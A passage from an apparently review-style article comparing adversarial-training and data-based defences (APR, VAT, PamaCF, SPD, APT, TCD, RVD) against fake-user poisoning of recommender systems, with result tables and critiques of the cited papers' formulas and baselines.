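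*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) used the same design to test a second variant, PamaCF. Both papers come from the same group and give almost identical figures for the undefended and APR-trained models, so they appear to share those runs and are not independent confirmation of each other. The PamaCF experiments add NeuMF, the neural-network model that APR-trained MF had beaten on accuracy in earlier work. Each figure is an average over five runs.

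### Results for APR

The table gives T-HR@50 in percent, first without a defence and then with APR:

| Dataset and model | Random | Bandwagon | DP | Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, MF | 0.148 → 0.201 | 0.120 → 0.184 | 0.201 → 0.034 | 0.246 → 0.261 |
| Gowalla, LightGCN | 0.234 → 0.090 | 0.639 → 0.332 | 0.231 → 0.190 | 0.718 → 0.655 |
| Yelp2018, MF | 0.035 → 0.012 | 0.073 → 0.057 | 0.223 → 0.185 | 0.153 → 0.098 |
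| Yelp2018, LightGCN | 0.381 → 0.291 | 1.286 → 1.052 | 0.451 → 0.370 | 1.761 → 1.139 |
| MIND, MF | 0.032 → 0.083 | 0.169 → 0.068 | 0.023 → 0.008 | – |
| MIND, LightGCN | 0.056 → 0.053 | 0.149 → 0.091 | 0.006 → 0.006 | – |

APR lowered exposure in 17 of the 22 comparisons, raised it in four and left it unchanged in one. The median change was a fall of about 20%.

These percentages correspond to small numbers of people. Under the Random attack on Gowalla, each target reached about 44 genuine users on average when MF had no defence and about 60 when it had APR. With APR, the number rose from 36 to 55 under Bandwagon and from 73 to 78 under Rev, but fell from 60 to 10 under DP. The attacker used about 300 fake accounts, more than the number of genuine users each target reached in any of these cases.

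With numbers this small, results vary a lot between runs. For the Random attack, the standard deviation was 0.030 points without a defence and 0.091 with APR, but the averages differed by only 0.053. The differences for Bandwagon and Rev are also too small to separate from chance. The fall under DP was 0.167 points, much larger than the standard deviations of about 0.02.

Seven of the 17 falls are larger than the two standard deviations added together, which is a simple and fairly strict test. One of the four rises also passes it, for MF on MIND under the Random attack, where the number of genuine users per target went from about 45 to 118. Most of the other changes are too uncertain to count individually, but their direction is still some evidence, particularly for LightGCN, where APR lowered exposure in ten of eleven comparisons and never raised it.

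With MF, the outcome depended on the attack and the dataset. Against DP, APR cut exposure by 83% on Gowalla but by only 17% on Yelp2018, and the smaller cut was within the variation between runs. Success on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of success on another. If APR worked against DP by removing narrow margins in general, exposure would probably have fallen by a similar amount on Yelp2018.

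APR also had mixed results on NeuMF. In the PamaCF experiments on Gowalla, Zhang and colleagues found that APR reduced T-HR@50 from 0.404% to 0.094% under the Random attack and from 0.887% to 0.477% under Bandwagon. Under Rev, however, APR doubled T-HR@50 from 0.210% to 0.426%, or from about 63 users per target to 127, an increase larger than the two standard deviations combined.

Embedding-perturbation training therefore gives some protection against fake users, but less consistently than against shifted embeddings, where APR reduced the damage on every dataset and at every perturbation size. An operator who adopts APR for MF cannot assume that it will help against a given attack, and in a few cases it may increase the damage.

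### SharpCF and the difference between accuracy and protection

Because the training of SharpCF was unstable on LightGCN and on MIND, Zhang and colleagues give results only for MF on the other two datasets:

| Dataset and training | Random | Bandwagon | DP | Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, no defence | 0.148 | 0.120 | 0.201 | 0.246 |
| Gowalla, SharpCF | 0.204 | 0.169 | 0.303 | 0.350 |
| Yelp2018, no defence | 0.035 | 0.073 | 0.223 | 0.153 |
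| Yelp2018, SharpCF | 0.034 | 0.072 | 0.226 | 0.152 |

On Gowalla, exposure rose by 38% to 51% under all four attacks. Only the rise under DP, from about 60 users per target to 90, clearly exceeds the variation between runs. On Yelp2018, SharpCF made almost no difference to exposure.

On clean data, the same models were more accurate than undefended MF. SharpCF raised HR@20 from 11.35% to 13.20% on Gowalla and from 3.76% to 3.93% on Yelp2018. The Gowalla model did not become harder to attack, as it should have if the flatter minima that SharpCF aims for protected against fake users. This fits the view that SharpCF helps the model learn broad patterns, including the pattern that several hundred fake users create together.

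With APR, too, a gain in accuracy is a poor guide to whether training has made a model safer. On Gowalla, APR raised the HR@20 of MF by 15% on clean data, but exposure fell clearly only under DP. With LightGCN, accuracy on clean data hardly changed. The PamaCF paper by Zhang and colleagues reports a recall@20 of 12.54% without a defence and 12.71% with APR. Under Bandwagon, recall fell slightly, from 12.50% to 12.18%, but exposure fell by almost half. (The VAT paper labels the same recall figures HR.)

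### Signs of uneven baselines

An oddity in the accuracy figures for undefended models on Gowalla makes some of these comparisons less trustworthy. Under the DP attack, undefended MF's NDCG@20 rose from 7.16% to 8.17%, while its HR@20 fell from 11.35% to 10.72%. Adding fake users seemed to make the model find fewer of the hidden choices but rank those it found much higher.

LightGCN's NDCG jumped in the same way, from 8.27% on clean data to 10.10% under DP and 10.25% under Rev. Both models had almost the same NDCG under Random and Bandwagon as on clean data. The defended models' accuracy barely depended on the attack. For example, MF with APR had an NDCG of 10.65% on clean data and 10.59% under DP.

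Fake users equal to 1% of the population are unlikely to improve NDCG by 14% in one model and 22% in another. More likely, the undefended models had different settings, or their NDCG was calculated differently, in the clean, Random and Bandwagon runs than in the DP and Rev runs. The ratio of NDCG to HR also suggests this. For undefended MF, it is about 0.63 in the first three sets of runs and about 0.76 in the other two. For MF with any of the defences, it is between 0.75 and 0.82 in all runs. The undefended models show no comparable jump on Yelp2018 or MIND.

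Some claimed gains in accuracy are therefore too large. VAT's NDCG on Gowalla is the same on clean data and under DP, but it is 52% higher than that of undefended MF on clean data and only 33% higher under DP.

Uneven training settings could also change exposure. In *Robust Recommendation Adversarial Training Based on Self-Purification Data Sanitization*, Long, Chen and Chen (2026) found that raising the learning rate of their own defence from 0.0005 to 0.001 improved resistance to the Bandwagon attack by 37% and to the Rev attack by 29%. Changing one ordinary training setting can therefore have a larger effect than APR typically does.

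The doubtful Gowalla runs include the two rises for MF under the Random and Bandwagon attacks and the two large falls for LightGCN under the same attacks. Without these four comparisons, there are 15 falls, two rises and one tie. Falls still outnumber rises, but the evidence that APR makes Random and Bandwagon attacks worse for MF on Gowalla is even weaker.

### VAT: perturbation size by how well the model fits a user

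APR uses one perturbation size for all users, while an attack reaches only a small share of them. Zhang and colleagues argue that large perturbations protect the exposed users but spoil recommendations for the others, while small ones leave the exposed users unprotected. They propose identifying which users are vulnerable and giving them larger perturbations.

To see whether the same users were always vulnerable, the researchers trained MF and LightGCN on Gowalla for 300 passes under the Random and Bandwagon attacks. Every 30 passes, they checked which users had a target item in their top 50 recommendations. Most users never had one, and almost none had one at every check. Most of the users who were affected at some point moved in and out of the affected group several times, so a fixed list of vulnerable users would soon be out of date.

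They then compared each user's training loss with whether the attack had affected that user. In LightGCN on Gowalla, the share of affected users was highest among those with a low loss, whose recorded choices the model ranked well, and generally declined as the loss rose. In one example, a well-fitted user's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.76 to the target, against 0.53 for a poorly fitted user. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Their explanation is that a model that has learned a user's genuine patterns closely also learns the false connections that fake users create between those patterns and the target.

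The finding is a correlation, and vector length could account for part of it. A user with a long vector tends to have large score margins and so a low loss. Under the BPR update rule, that user's score for the target also changes more when a fake user with similar tastes moves the target's vector. Long vectors would then produce both the low loss and the vulnerability, without making the user's recommendations more accurate.

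VAT follows the APR procedure but limits the shift for user $u$ to

$$\epsilon_u = \rho\, g(L_u), \qquad g(L_u) = \sigma\!\left(\left(\frac{L_u - \bar{L}}{\bar{L}}\right)^{-1}\right),$$

where $L_u$ is the user's current loss, $\bar{L}$ is the average over all users and $\rho$ is the largest possible perturbation size. The stated aim is for $g$ to be large when the loss is low. As printed, the formula does roughly the reverse:

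| User's loss divided by the average | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of g as printed | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

A user with half the average loss, whom VAT should protect strongly, gets 12% of the maximum shift, while a user with one and a half times the average gets 88%. The function jumps from 0 to 1 at the average, where it is undefined because it would require dividing by zero. Changing the sign inside $\sigma$ would give the larger shifts to users with below-average loss, but the jump would remain. Users just below the average would then get the largest shifts, and the best-fitted users would get somewhat less.

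Long and colleagues reprint the formula unchanged and also write that low-loss users receive high scores. The error may be only in the printed formula. If it is also in the code used for the experiments, VAT succeeded by giving larger shifts to poorly fitted users, and its results would be evidence against the explanation for why it works. Checking VAT's public code should settle this.

### VAT's results

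Zhang and colleagues found lower exposure with VAT than without a defence in all 22 comparisons. The reduction exceeded the two standard deviations combined in 14 of them, compared with seven for APR. Exposure was also lower with VAT than with APR in every comparison, but the difference exceeded the combined standard deviations in only seven. On Gowalla with MF, the number of genuine users per target under Rev was about 31 with VAT, 78 with APR and 73 without a defence.

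VAT's reported reduction in T-HR@50 averages 21.53% relative to the best competing method in each comparison. VAT was the best method in 20 comparisons. A denoising method did better under the Random attack with LightGCN on Yelp2018, and a detector based on a large language model did better under the same attack with MF on MIND. The listed gains average 21.53% only if these two defeats count as zero, and about 18% if they count as losses.

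VAT also raised accuracy. On clean Gowalla data, MF had an HR@20 of 13.42% with VAT and 13.06% with APR. In a separate test on Gowalla, VAT outperformed the other methods both when the fake users promoted popular items and against a version of DP adapted to the defence.

A real service does not know which item an attacker will promote, so it cannot tune its defence by measuring T-HR@50. On Gowalla, exposure fell as $\rho$ rose and levelled off above 0.6, while accuracy was best with $\rho$ between 0.5 and 0.8. A service that tuned VAT only for accuracy would therefore probably have ended up close to the best setting for defence.

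To explain VAT's advantage over APR, the paper shows individual users' top-10 lists under the Bandwagon attack. With a uniform shift of 0.2, a poorly fitted user kept good recommendations, but a well-fitted user still saw the target. With a shift of 0.7, the target disappeared from the well-fitted user's list, but the poorly fitted user's recommendations got worse. VAT avoided both problems. These few cases illustrate the idea but cannot show that the choice of whom to perturb caused the improvement. A more informative control would assign the same set of perturbation sizes to users at random, which would also show whether the direction of $g$ matters.

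### PamaCF: perturbation size by embedding length

PamaCF (Personalized Magnitude Adversarial Collaborative Filtering) bases its rule for how far to shift each user's vector in training on theorems about a simplified, single-item recommender. The theorems suggest that users with longer vectors can tolerate larger shifts. Zhang and colleagues first looked for such limits in MF on Gowalla under the Random attack. For each of five users, NDCG@20 rose with the size of the shift up to a point that differed between users, then dropped sharply.

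The perturbation size for user $u$ is

$$\epsilon_u = \rho\, \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert w_u \rVert - \bar{w}}{\bar{w}}\right),$$

where $\lVert w_u \rVert$ is the length of the user's vector and $\bar{w}$ is the average length over all users. Training otherwise follows the APR procedure. PamaCF shifts all three vectors in a triple by the user's $\epsilon_u$ and recalculates the sizes as the vectors change.

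Suppose the average vector length is 1 and $\rho$ is 0.9. A user vector of length 0.5 shifts by 0.34, one of average length by 0.45, and one of length 2 by 0.66. The longest vector shifts furthest, but only by 33% of its length, compared with 68% for the shortest.

PamaCF's $\rho$ and APR's $\epsilon$ are not directly comparable, because PamaCF scales $\rho$ by a multiplier for each user. The multiplier is 0.5 for a user whose embedding has average length, so a $\rho$ of 0.9 means a shift of 0.45. Zhang and colleagues present PamaCF's higher best value as a sign that personal limits allow larger shifts, but comparing the average shifts actually applied would be fairer.

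Under PamaCF, a model can still look robust to shifted embeddings just by lengthening all its vectors. If every user vector doubles in length, the average length doubles too, so each shift stays the same size. This matters less in a test with fake users, because T-HR@50 depends only on the rankings.

The next table gives T-HR@50 in percent for both variants, with VAT first and PamaCF second. For LightGCN, PamaCF has results only on Gowalla.

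| Dataset and model | Random | Bandwagon | DP | Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, MF | 0.121 / 0.070 | 0.101 / 0.064 | 0.028 / 0.021 | 0.103 / 0.079 |
| Gowalla, LightGCN | 0.089 / 0.053 | 0.259 / 0.194 | 0.141 / 0.116 | 0.456 / 0.336 |
| Yelp2018, MF | 0.010 / 0.010 | 0.040 / 0.028 | 0.142 / 0.135 | 0.090 / 0.045 |
| Yelp2018, LightGCN | 0.082 / – | 0.694 / – | 0.365 / – | 0.927 / – |
| MIND, MF | 0.026 / 0.012 | 0.032 / 0.016 | 0.002 / 0.000 | – |
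| MIND, LightGCN | 0.032 / – | 0.065 / – | 0.003 / – | – |

For MF on Gowalla, PamaCF reduced exposure under all four attacks by more than the sum of the standard deviations of the defended and undefended results. The number of genuine users exposed to each target fell from 44 to 21 under Random, from 36 to 19 under Bandwagon, from 60 to 6 under DP and from 73 to 24 under Rev. The Random and Bandwagon comparisons use the undefended runs with the odd NDCG figures, but the DP and Rev comparisons do not.

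The PamaCF experiments did not include VAT as a competitor. Since the baseline figures match, it is reasonable to set the published results side by side, and PamaCF has lower exposure in 14 of the 15 comparisons that both papers cover. Only two of the differences, both on MIND, exceed the combined standard deviations. The two methods also give similar accuracy on clean data:

| HR@20 with MF, clean data | No defence | APR | VAT | PamaCF |
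|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | 11.35% | 13.06% | 13.42% | 13.48% |
| Yelp2018 | 3.76% | 4.09% | 4.11% | 4.18% |
| MIND | 1.20% | 1.22% | 1.26% | 1.30% |

NeuMF was the hardest model for PamaCF to protect. Under the Rev attack, PamaCF lowered T-HR@50 from 0.210% to 0.186%, a change well within the variation, whereas APR doubled it. The paper gives PamaCF's average reduction in exposure, relative to the best competing method, as 44.92% in one place and 49.92% in another. The individual gains listed for MF average about 49%.

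PamaCF's rule is the better supported of the two variants, since its formula does what the text describes and gives the largest shifts to users with long vectors, whose scores fake users can change most. But all the evidence for both methods comes from one group and one set of attacks with five targets each. In the hardest setting, LightGCN on Yelp2018 under the Rev attack, each target still appeared in the top-50 lists of about 290 genuine users with VAT, compared with 560 without a defence.

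### SPD: replacing the clicks of vulnerable users

Long and colleagues accept VAT's account of which users are vulnerable but argue that perturbations alone give users only limited protection. A large shift raises a vulnerable user's loss, so VAT then treats that user as less vulnerable and applies a smaller shift, while the fake clicks remain in the training data. This criticism follows from VAT as described in words, but under the printed formula, which Long and colleagues repeat, the shift would increase when a user's loss rose from below to above the average.

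The paper's method, self-purification data sanitization (SPD), combines VAT with changes to the data. At the end of each pass, it ranks all users by vulnerability score and selects the top 1%. It then replaces these users' recorded interactions with the items the current model predicts they are most likely to choose. Using 25 items per user worked best. The next pass trains on the altered data. The paper is inconsistent about what SPD replaces, referring at different points to labels, interactions and embeddings.

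SPD's reported reductions in attack success are much larger than those of VAT or PamaCF. For MF on Gowalla under the DP attack, T-HR@50 was 0.006% with SPD and 0.028% with VAT. For LightGCN under Rev, it was 0.026% with SPD and 0.456% with VAT, which means each target item appeared in the top 50 of about 8 genuine users instead of 136. On average, SPD reduced attack success by 64.38% relative to VAT. It was less accurate than VAT on clean Gowalla data, with an HR@20 of 12.75% against 13.42%.

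In an ablation experiment, Long et al. kept the replacement step but removed the perturbations. Exposure under the Random attack rose to 1.643%, or about 490 users per target, which is eleven times the undefended figure. Once the model ranks the target among a user's 25 most likely choices, the replacement step can write the target into that user's history. This counts as a real choice in the next pass, which raises the target further. The complete method therefore works only if the perturbations keep the target out of the predictions.

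Changing the data of 1% of users has a surprisingly large effect on everyone else. The attack also added fake users equal to 1% of the genuine ones, and SPD ranks all accounts together because it cannot tell which are fake. If the fake users have unusually low losses, which is plausible because they all choose the same targets, they may make up most of the selected group. SPD would then be removing the attack from the data, much as a detector does. Long and colleagues do not report how many of the selected accounts were fake. When they raised the share of fake users to 2% and 3% under Rev, SPD lost much less of its protection than VAT. That result does not rule out the explanation, since SPD selects a new group after every pass.

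Several figures in the paper are also probably copying errors. SPD's clean accuracy on Yelp2018, 4.112% for HR@20 and 3.234% for NDCG@20, matches VAT's published result to the third decimal, including the standard deviations. Its NDCG on Yelp2018 under Rev, 3.205% with a standard deviation of 0.024, is identical to APR's. Separate training runs of different methods would hardly ever agree so closely.

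The figures for undefended MF also match the earlier papers exactly, which suggests that Long and colleagues took them from those papers without rerunning the models. If so, SPD's advantage may partly reflect differences in training, such as its fixed 40 passes. The learning rate is another concern, because Long and colleagues justify it by the low success of the attacks at that value, and an operator who did not know the target could not have chosen it that way. The results make SPD worth testing independently, but they are not yet good evidence that it is several times better than VAT.

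### Scoring links in the graph for robustness

*Improving Graph Neural Networks via Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Wang, 2024) uses adversarial robustness to decide which parts of a graph to trust. Wang argues that bad links are hard to identify directly because nobody knows what the correct graph looks like. The original version of the method therefore scores each node by how far a graph neural network separates it from its neighbours in the graph. Small errors in the graph are likely to disturb nodes with high scores.

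In that version, the network learned only from the 40% of nodes with the lowest scores. Each remaining node received the label of the class whose average features were closest to its own. On Cora, a standard dataset for classifying nodes in a graph, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 91.1%.

A December 2025 revision applies robustness scores to recommenders by scoring links between pairs of users and giving the least robust links less weight in predictions. APR and its variants instead change how the model learns its embeddings. The reweighting could weaken an attack that works through similarity between fake and genuine users, if links to fake users score as less robust than links between genuine users with similar tastes. The Cora experiment cannot test this condition because its data contains no fake users and it measures classification accuracy.

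## Training with simulated fake users

APR lowered the exposure of target items in most tests with injected profiles, but many of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Wu, Lian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Fight Fire with Fire* that small shifts in a model's parameters do not match how poisoning works, since an attacker adds whole users to the data and the model learns from them as it does from anyone else. Practical recommenders are very good at fitting their training data, so Wu and colleagues expect training against small shifts to protect them poorly.

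Supporters of perturbation training reply that fake users do their damage through the embeddings. Wang, who proposed scoring links in a graph for robustness, writes that poisoning often appears as shifts in the embeddings, so a defender can train against these shifts without knowing how the attack works. Both positions can be right, since fake users do shift embeddings but can shift them further than the perturbation size. This would explain why APR, and to a lesser extent VAT and PamaCF, protect only partially.

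### Adversarial poisoning training

Wu and colleagues' alternative is adversarial poisoning training (APT), in which the defender adds fake users of his own. They call these ERM users, after empirical risk minimisation. Empirical risk is the average loss on the training data, and the defender chooses the ERM users' ratings so that training on them lowers it. The procedure is a loop:

1. Train the recommender on the available data, which may already contain an attacker's accounts.
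2. Generate candidate users, each with ratings for some of the items.
3. Estimate how much the training loss would change if each candidate joined the data.
4. Add the candidates with the largest estimated reductions and train again.
5. Repeat with new candidates, because the most useful additions depend on the current embeddings.

As a formula, the defender looks for a set of users $D^*$ to add to the data $D$:

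$$\min_{D^*} R(\hat{\Theta}), \qquad \hat{\Theta} = \arg\min_{\Theta} L(\Theta;\, D \cup D^*),$$

where $R$ is the average loss on the existing data and $L$ is the loss that training minimises. A poisoning attack has the same two levels, except that the attacker chooses his users to promote an item. APR pits a harmful shift against the model. In APT, the added users and the training both lower the loss, so the method is "adversarial" only in borrowing the attacker's technique.

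### Estimating a user's influence

To measure the candidates' effects exactly, the defender would have to retrain the model once for each candidate, with that candidate included. Wu and colleagues instead estimate each effect with an influence function, a statistical tool that predicts how a trained model would change if one data point counted slightly more.

Let $\ell(z, \hat{\Theta})$ be the loss on a rating $z$, and let $\delta$ be a small extra weight on that rating. In the standard form of the method, the trained parameters and the average loss change at the rates

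$$\frac{d\hat{\Theta}}{d\delta} = -H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z, \hat{\Theta}), \qquad \mathcal{I}(z) = \frac{dR}{d\delta} = -\nabla R(\hat{\Theta})^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z, \hat{\Theta}).$$

The matrix $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It measures how strongly the rest of the data constrains each parameter. Adding one rating to $n$ others corresponds to $\delta = 1/n$, and a user's influence is the sum of the influences of their ratings. A negative influence means the candidate would lower the loss.

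The simplest model has one parameter, the predicted rating of one film, and a squared-error loss. Ten ratings with an average of 3 stars give a prediction of 3. For a new rating of 5, the gradient is $2(3 - 5) = -4$ and $H$ is 2, so the prediction changes at a rate of 2. With $\delta = 1/10$, the formula gives a rise of 0.2, to 3.2. Retraining would give 35/11, or about 3.18, so the estimate is close but slightly too high.

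The calculation is harder for real models. MF with 64 numbers per vector has 168,000 parameters on MovieLens 100K, a dataset of 943 users and 1,682 films, so its Hessian has about 28 billion entries. Programs therefore approximate the product of $H^{-1}$ and the gradient without building the Hessian. The formula also assumes that the loss is smooth and the Hessian is invertible, which is not always true for MF.

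Another difficulty is that $\nabla R$ is zero at an exact minimum of $R$, so every candidate would score zero. The scores are informative only if training stops before the minimum or if $R$ differs from the loss that training minimises, for instance because $R$ omits the penalty on long vectors.

### What Wu and colleagues proved and tested

Wu and colleagues prove that APT raises the upper bound of poisoning robustness, and claim to be the first to prove that adversarial training makes recommenders more robust. However, a higher upper bound only makes greater robustness possible and doesn't ensure that a trained model achieves it. A lower bound would be more useful to an operator, such as a proof that no group of 300 fake users could put an item in more than 1% of genuine users' lists.

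Wu and colleagues tested APT against five poisoning attacks on four datasets and found that it improved robustness significantly more than the competing defences. In most cases, it also made the model more accurate on new data. The public code for *Fight Fire with Fire* covers MovieLens 100K, MovieLens 1M, FilmTrust (a small dataset of film ratings) and Yelp, and adds 50 ERM users by default.

The default of 50 ERM users is a large addition to some of these datasets and a small one to others. Later work by some of the same authors uses versions with 796 users in FilmTrust, 943 in MovieLens 100K, 6,040 in MovieLens 1M and 14,575 in Yelp. It injects fake users equal to about 3% of each dataset's users, or about 24, 28, 181 and 437 respectively. Fifty ERM users would outnumber the attacker's accounts on FilmTrust and MovieLens 100K, but would be only about a ninth as many on Yelp.

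The journal version by Wu, Lian and colleagues (2023), *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning for Robust Recommender Systems*, keeps APT and adds an attack called Infmix. A generator, Usermix, produces realistic profiles even when the attacker knows only a few real users. An influence function then estimates the harm each profile would do, and the attacker injects the most harmful ones. APT uses the same kind of estimate, but to find users that lower the training loss rather than users that promote the attacker's item. Wu and colleagues tested Infmix on six recommenders and four datasets.

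### How added users could dilute an attack

Suppose a recommender uses each film's average rating as its prediction. Ten genuine users gave the target film 2 stars and 30 fake users gave it 5, so the prediction is 4.25. If the defender adds 50 users who give it 2 stars, the prediction falls to 3.0. With 300 fake users, the same 50 additions would lower the prediction only from 4.90 to 4.5. The defender has to add more users to counter a larger attack, but does not know how large the attack is.

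The example also assumes that the defender knows the right rating. ERM users lower the loss on the existing data, where three quarters of the target's ratings are fake. In this model the loss is lowest when the predicted rating is 4.25, so an added user who gives 2 stars raises the loss. An added user who rates the film 4.25 doesn't change the prediction, so the attack still works. A target with one genuine rating is even harder to protect, because almost all the evidence about it comes from the attacker.

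If APT helps, it must work mainly through the connections between items, which a simple average ignores. In sparse data, many users have rated only a few films, so the vectors of those films depend on little evidence. ERM users who follow widespread tastes add evidence about which films the same people like. Fake users then have less effect on the vectors of their filler items, and genuine users' vectors are less likely to move towards the target.

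That benefit weakens as fake users make up more of the pattern that the ERM users reinforce. Generating candidates from accounts the service has verified could reduce this risk, but would leave less data to work with.

### Three models that label data for one another

In *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) also blame sparse data for the weakness of recommenders. Three of them, Chenwang Wu, Defu Lian and Enhong Chen, had worked on APT. The paper's method, triple cooperative defence (TCD), fills gaps in existing users' ratings without adding or removing users.

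TCD first trains three MF models for a few passes on the same ratings. In every later pass, it creates new training labels for each model from the predictions of the other two. Those two models predict a rating for every film that a user has not rated, and TCD rounds the predictions to permitted values. If they predict 3.8 and 4.1 stars, both round to 4, and the third model receives 4 stars as an additional training label. If they predict 3.4 and 3.8, the rounded values differ, and the third model receives no label for that film. After training, the service uses only one of the models, so recommendations take no longer than before.

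MovieLens 100K has about 1.59 million possible user-film pairs, of which 100,000 have ratings. If the models agreed on half of the rest, the additional labels would outnumber the original ratings by more than seven to one. For an obscure target film, nearly all the labels would belong to genuine users and could easily outweigh 28 fake accounts.

The labels help only if they do not reproduce the effects of the attack. All three models start from the same poisoned data, so their agreement is not independent evidence that a label is correct. Wang and colleagues considered giving each model a different part of the data, but this would have left many users with too few ratings to train on. Creating labels early may help, because the models may by then have learned general tastes but little of the attack. On MovieLens 100K, the program creates the first labels after only four of 40 training passes.

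Wang and colleagues compared TCD with two forms of parameter perturbation, one with harmful shifts and the other with random shifts. The attacker knew 40% of the data and added fake users equal to 3% of the real ones. The results are averages over 30 runs. Among the attacks were PGA, which optimises fake ratings by gradient steps, and AUSH, which trains a neural network to produce lifelike profiles. TNA comes from Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attack*. It uses an influence function to select the genuine users who most affect other people's recommendations, and designs the fake ratings around them. The table gives T-HR@50 in percent for target films with fewer than five ratings, first without a defence, then with harmful shifts and then with TCD:

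| Attack | MovieLens 100K: none / shifts / TCD | MovieLens 1M: none / shifts / TCD |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.4 / 15.8 / 0.1 | 78.0 / 67.0 / 2.6 |
| AUSH | 28.2 / 23.4 / 0.1 | 98.1 / 96.4 / 3.4 |
| PGA | 41.5 / 59.5 / 0.2 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 3.0 |
| TNA | 41.5 / 51.5 / 0.2 | 94.9 / 95.0 / 2.9 |
| DP | 83.0 / 88.6 / 0.3 | 97.4 / 97.3 / 14.4 |

These values are hundreds of times higher than those for MF on Gowalla, where undefended exposure stayed below 0.3%. The larger attack and the smaller catalogue explain some of the difference, since 50 films are 3% of MovieLens 100K. The training data probably matters more. When a model learns star ratings only from rated pairs, its training data contains about 28 top ratings for the target and hardly any low ones. With BPR, genuine users' triples also lower the target's score.

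Perturbation training gave little protection in this setting and increased exposure in four of the five attacks on MovieLens 100K. It also reduced accuracy. In one set of runs on MovieLens 1M, HR@50 for genuine users' hidden choices fell from 10.3% to 8.6% after the attack. Perturbation training lowered it to 4.9%, whereas TCD raised it to 12.6%. Wang and colleagues used a single noise limit of 0.03, chosen as a compromise between robustness and accuracy. In earlier tests of APR with the BPR loss, the limit was chosen from ten values and accuracy mostly improved, so these results are weak evidence of how a well-tuned APR would perform.

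TCD did much worse against two stronger attacks that Wang and colleagues designed. CoAttack optimises all the fake profiles together while the attacker trains a copy of the recommender. GCoAttack does the same against a copy that TCD is defending. On MovieLens 100K, TCD reduced the exposure of unpopular targets under GCoAttack from 98.7% to 0.7%. On MovieLens 1M, however, exposure with TCD was still 86.4% under GCoAttack and 80.5% under CoAttack.

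CoAttack was nearly as effective even though the attacker had not prepared for TCD, so knowledge of the defence explains only a small part of the failure. Having too few labels may be another cause. To save time, Wang and colleagues used only 20% of the agreed labels on MovieLens 1M, and they found that robustness generally increased with that share. They also suspect that AUSH's lifelike profiles introduce false labels, which do the most harm when there are few correct ones to outweigh them.

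### Fine-tuning before each recommendation

Real-time Vicinal Defense (RVD) acts when a user requests recommendations and leaves the training procedure unchanged. In *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense*, Xu, Wu and Lian (2023) argue that APR was designed for attacks on a trained model and is weaker against poisoning. When they plotted the learned representations of fake and genuine users, the two groups overlapped, so deleting suspicious accounts would have removed genuine ones too.

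For each request, RVD finds the $k$ users whose embeddings are closest to the requesting user's. It trains the model a little more on their data, makes the recommendations and restores the old parameters before the next request. The neighbours may include fake users, but Xu and colleagues expect few of them. If fake users make up 3% of the genuine number and are spread evenly, a group of 12 neighbours has about a 70% chance of containing none. An attacker can make fake neighbours more likely by placing fake users close to genuine ones, as Usermix does by blending the ratings of two users.

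Xu and colleagues' first theorem bounds how far the fine-tuned model's loss on the neighbours' data is from the lowest possible value. It assumes a loss that is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with curvature of at least $m$), has a slope of at most $L$ and curvature of at most $M$. After enough initial training on $n$ entries and $I$ further steps on $k$ of them, the gap is

$$O\!\left(\frac{M L^2 \gamma^{2I}}{m^2} \log^2 \frac{n}{k}\right), \qquad \gamma = \frac{M-m}{M+m}.$$

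The published statement has $M$ in the denominator, but the proof leads to the form above. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, the gap shrinks with each fine-tuning step, and the model depends less on data from outside the neighbourhood. The theorem does not limit the number of fake users inside the neighbourhood. It also does not apply directly to MF, because it assumes strong convexity and the MF loss is not convex in the user and item vectors together. A second theorem assumes only ordinary convexity, but the MF loss does not meet that condition either.

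The experiments injected fake users equal to about 3% of the real ones to promote five unpopular items. MixRand is a version of Infmix without the influence-based selection, and the Average attack is a close relative of Random that chooses the ratings of filler items differently. For MF, T-HR@50 in percent was:

| Attack | MovieLens 1M: none / APR / RVD | FilmTrust: none / APR / RVD |
|---|---|---|
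| Random | 97.6 / 2.9 / 0.4 | 69.0 / 25.6 / 10.8 |
| Average | 99.8 / 50.1 / 0.1 | 56.5 / 19.9 / 13.6 |
| AUSH | 99.9 / 59.6 / 1.1 | 86.4 / 66.4 / 36.2 |
| PGA | 92.8 / 45.3 / 0.4 | 54.2 / 18.4 / 12.8 |
| TNA | 99.8 / 46.2 / 0.2 | 86.9 / 67.6 / 84.9 |
| MixRand | 100.0 / 77.3 / 4.2 | 90.0 / 79.4 / 89.1 |
| Infmix | 100.0 / 99.5 / 56.4 | 88.6 / 79.2 / 87.3 |

RVD nearly eliminated exposure on MovieLens 1M under every attack except Infmix. Robust matrix factorization, an older method that fits the rating matrix with a different objective, held exposure under Infmix to 2.7%. On FilmTrust, RVD hardly helped against TNA, MixRand or Infmix, and APR did better. The reason may be the choice of $k$, the number of neighbours. RVD used 12 on MovieLens 1M but 650 on FilmTrust, which has only 796 genuine users, and fine-tuning on most of the dataset restores most of the attack's effect.

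APR performed better here than expected from the argument against perturbation training. It reduced exposure in all seven attacks on each of MovieLens 1M, MovieLens 100K and FilmTrust. But on Yelp, where Xu and colleagues counted the top 500 of 25,602 businesses, it increased exposure in six of seven attacks. Under the Average attack, exposure rose from 16.3% to 97.8%. Across all four datasets, APR reduced exposure in 22 of 28 cases, about the same proportion as in the tests with BPR-trained models on Gowalla, Yelp2018 and MIND.

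Xu and colleagues report that RVD lowered exposure on Yelp to between 14.8% and 19.8% for MF. The seven exposure figures are identical, in the same order, to the accuracy figures they give for undefended MF on MovieLens 100K. One of the two rows is almost certainly a copying error, so the Yelp result needs checking. With CDAE, a neural recommender, RVD left exposure on Yelp at 91.9% under Infmix.

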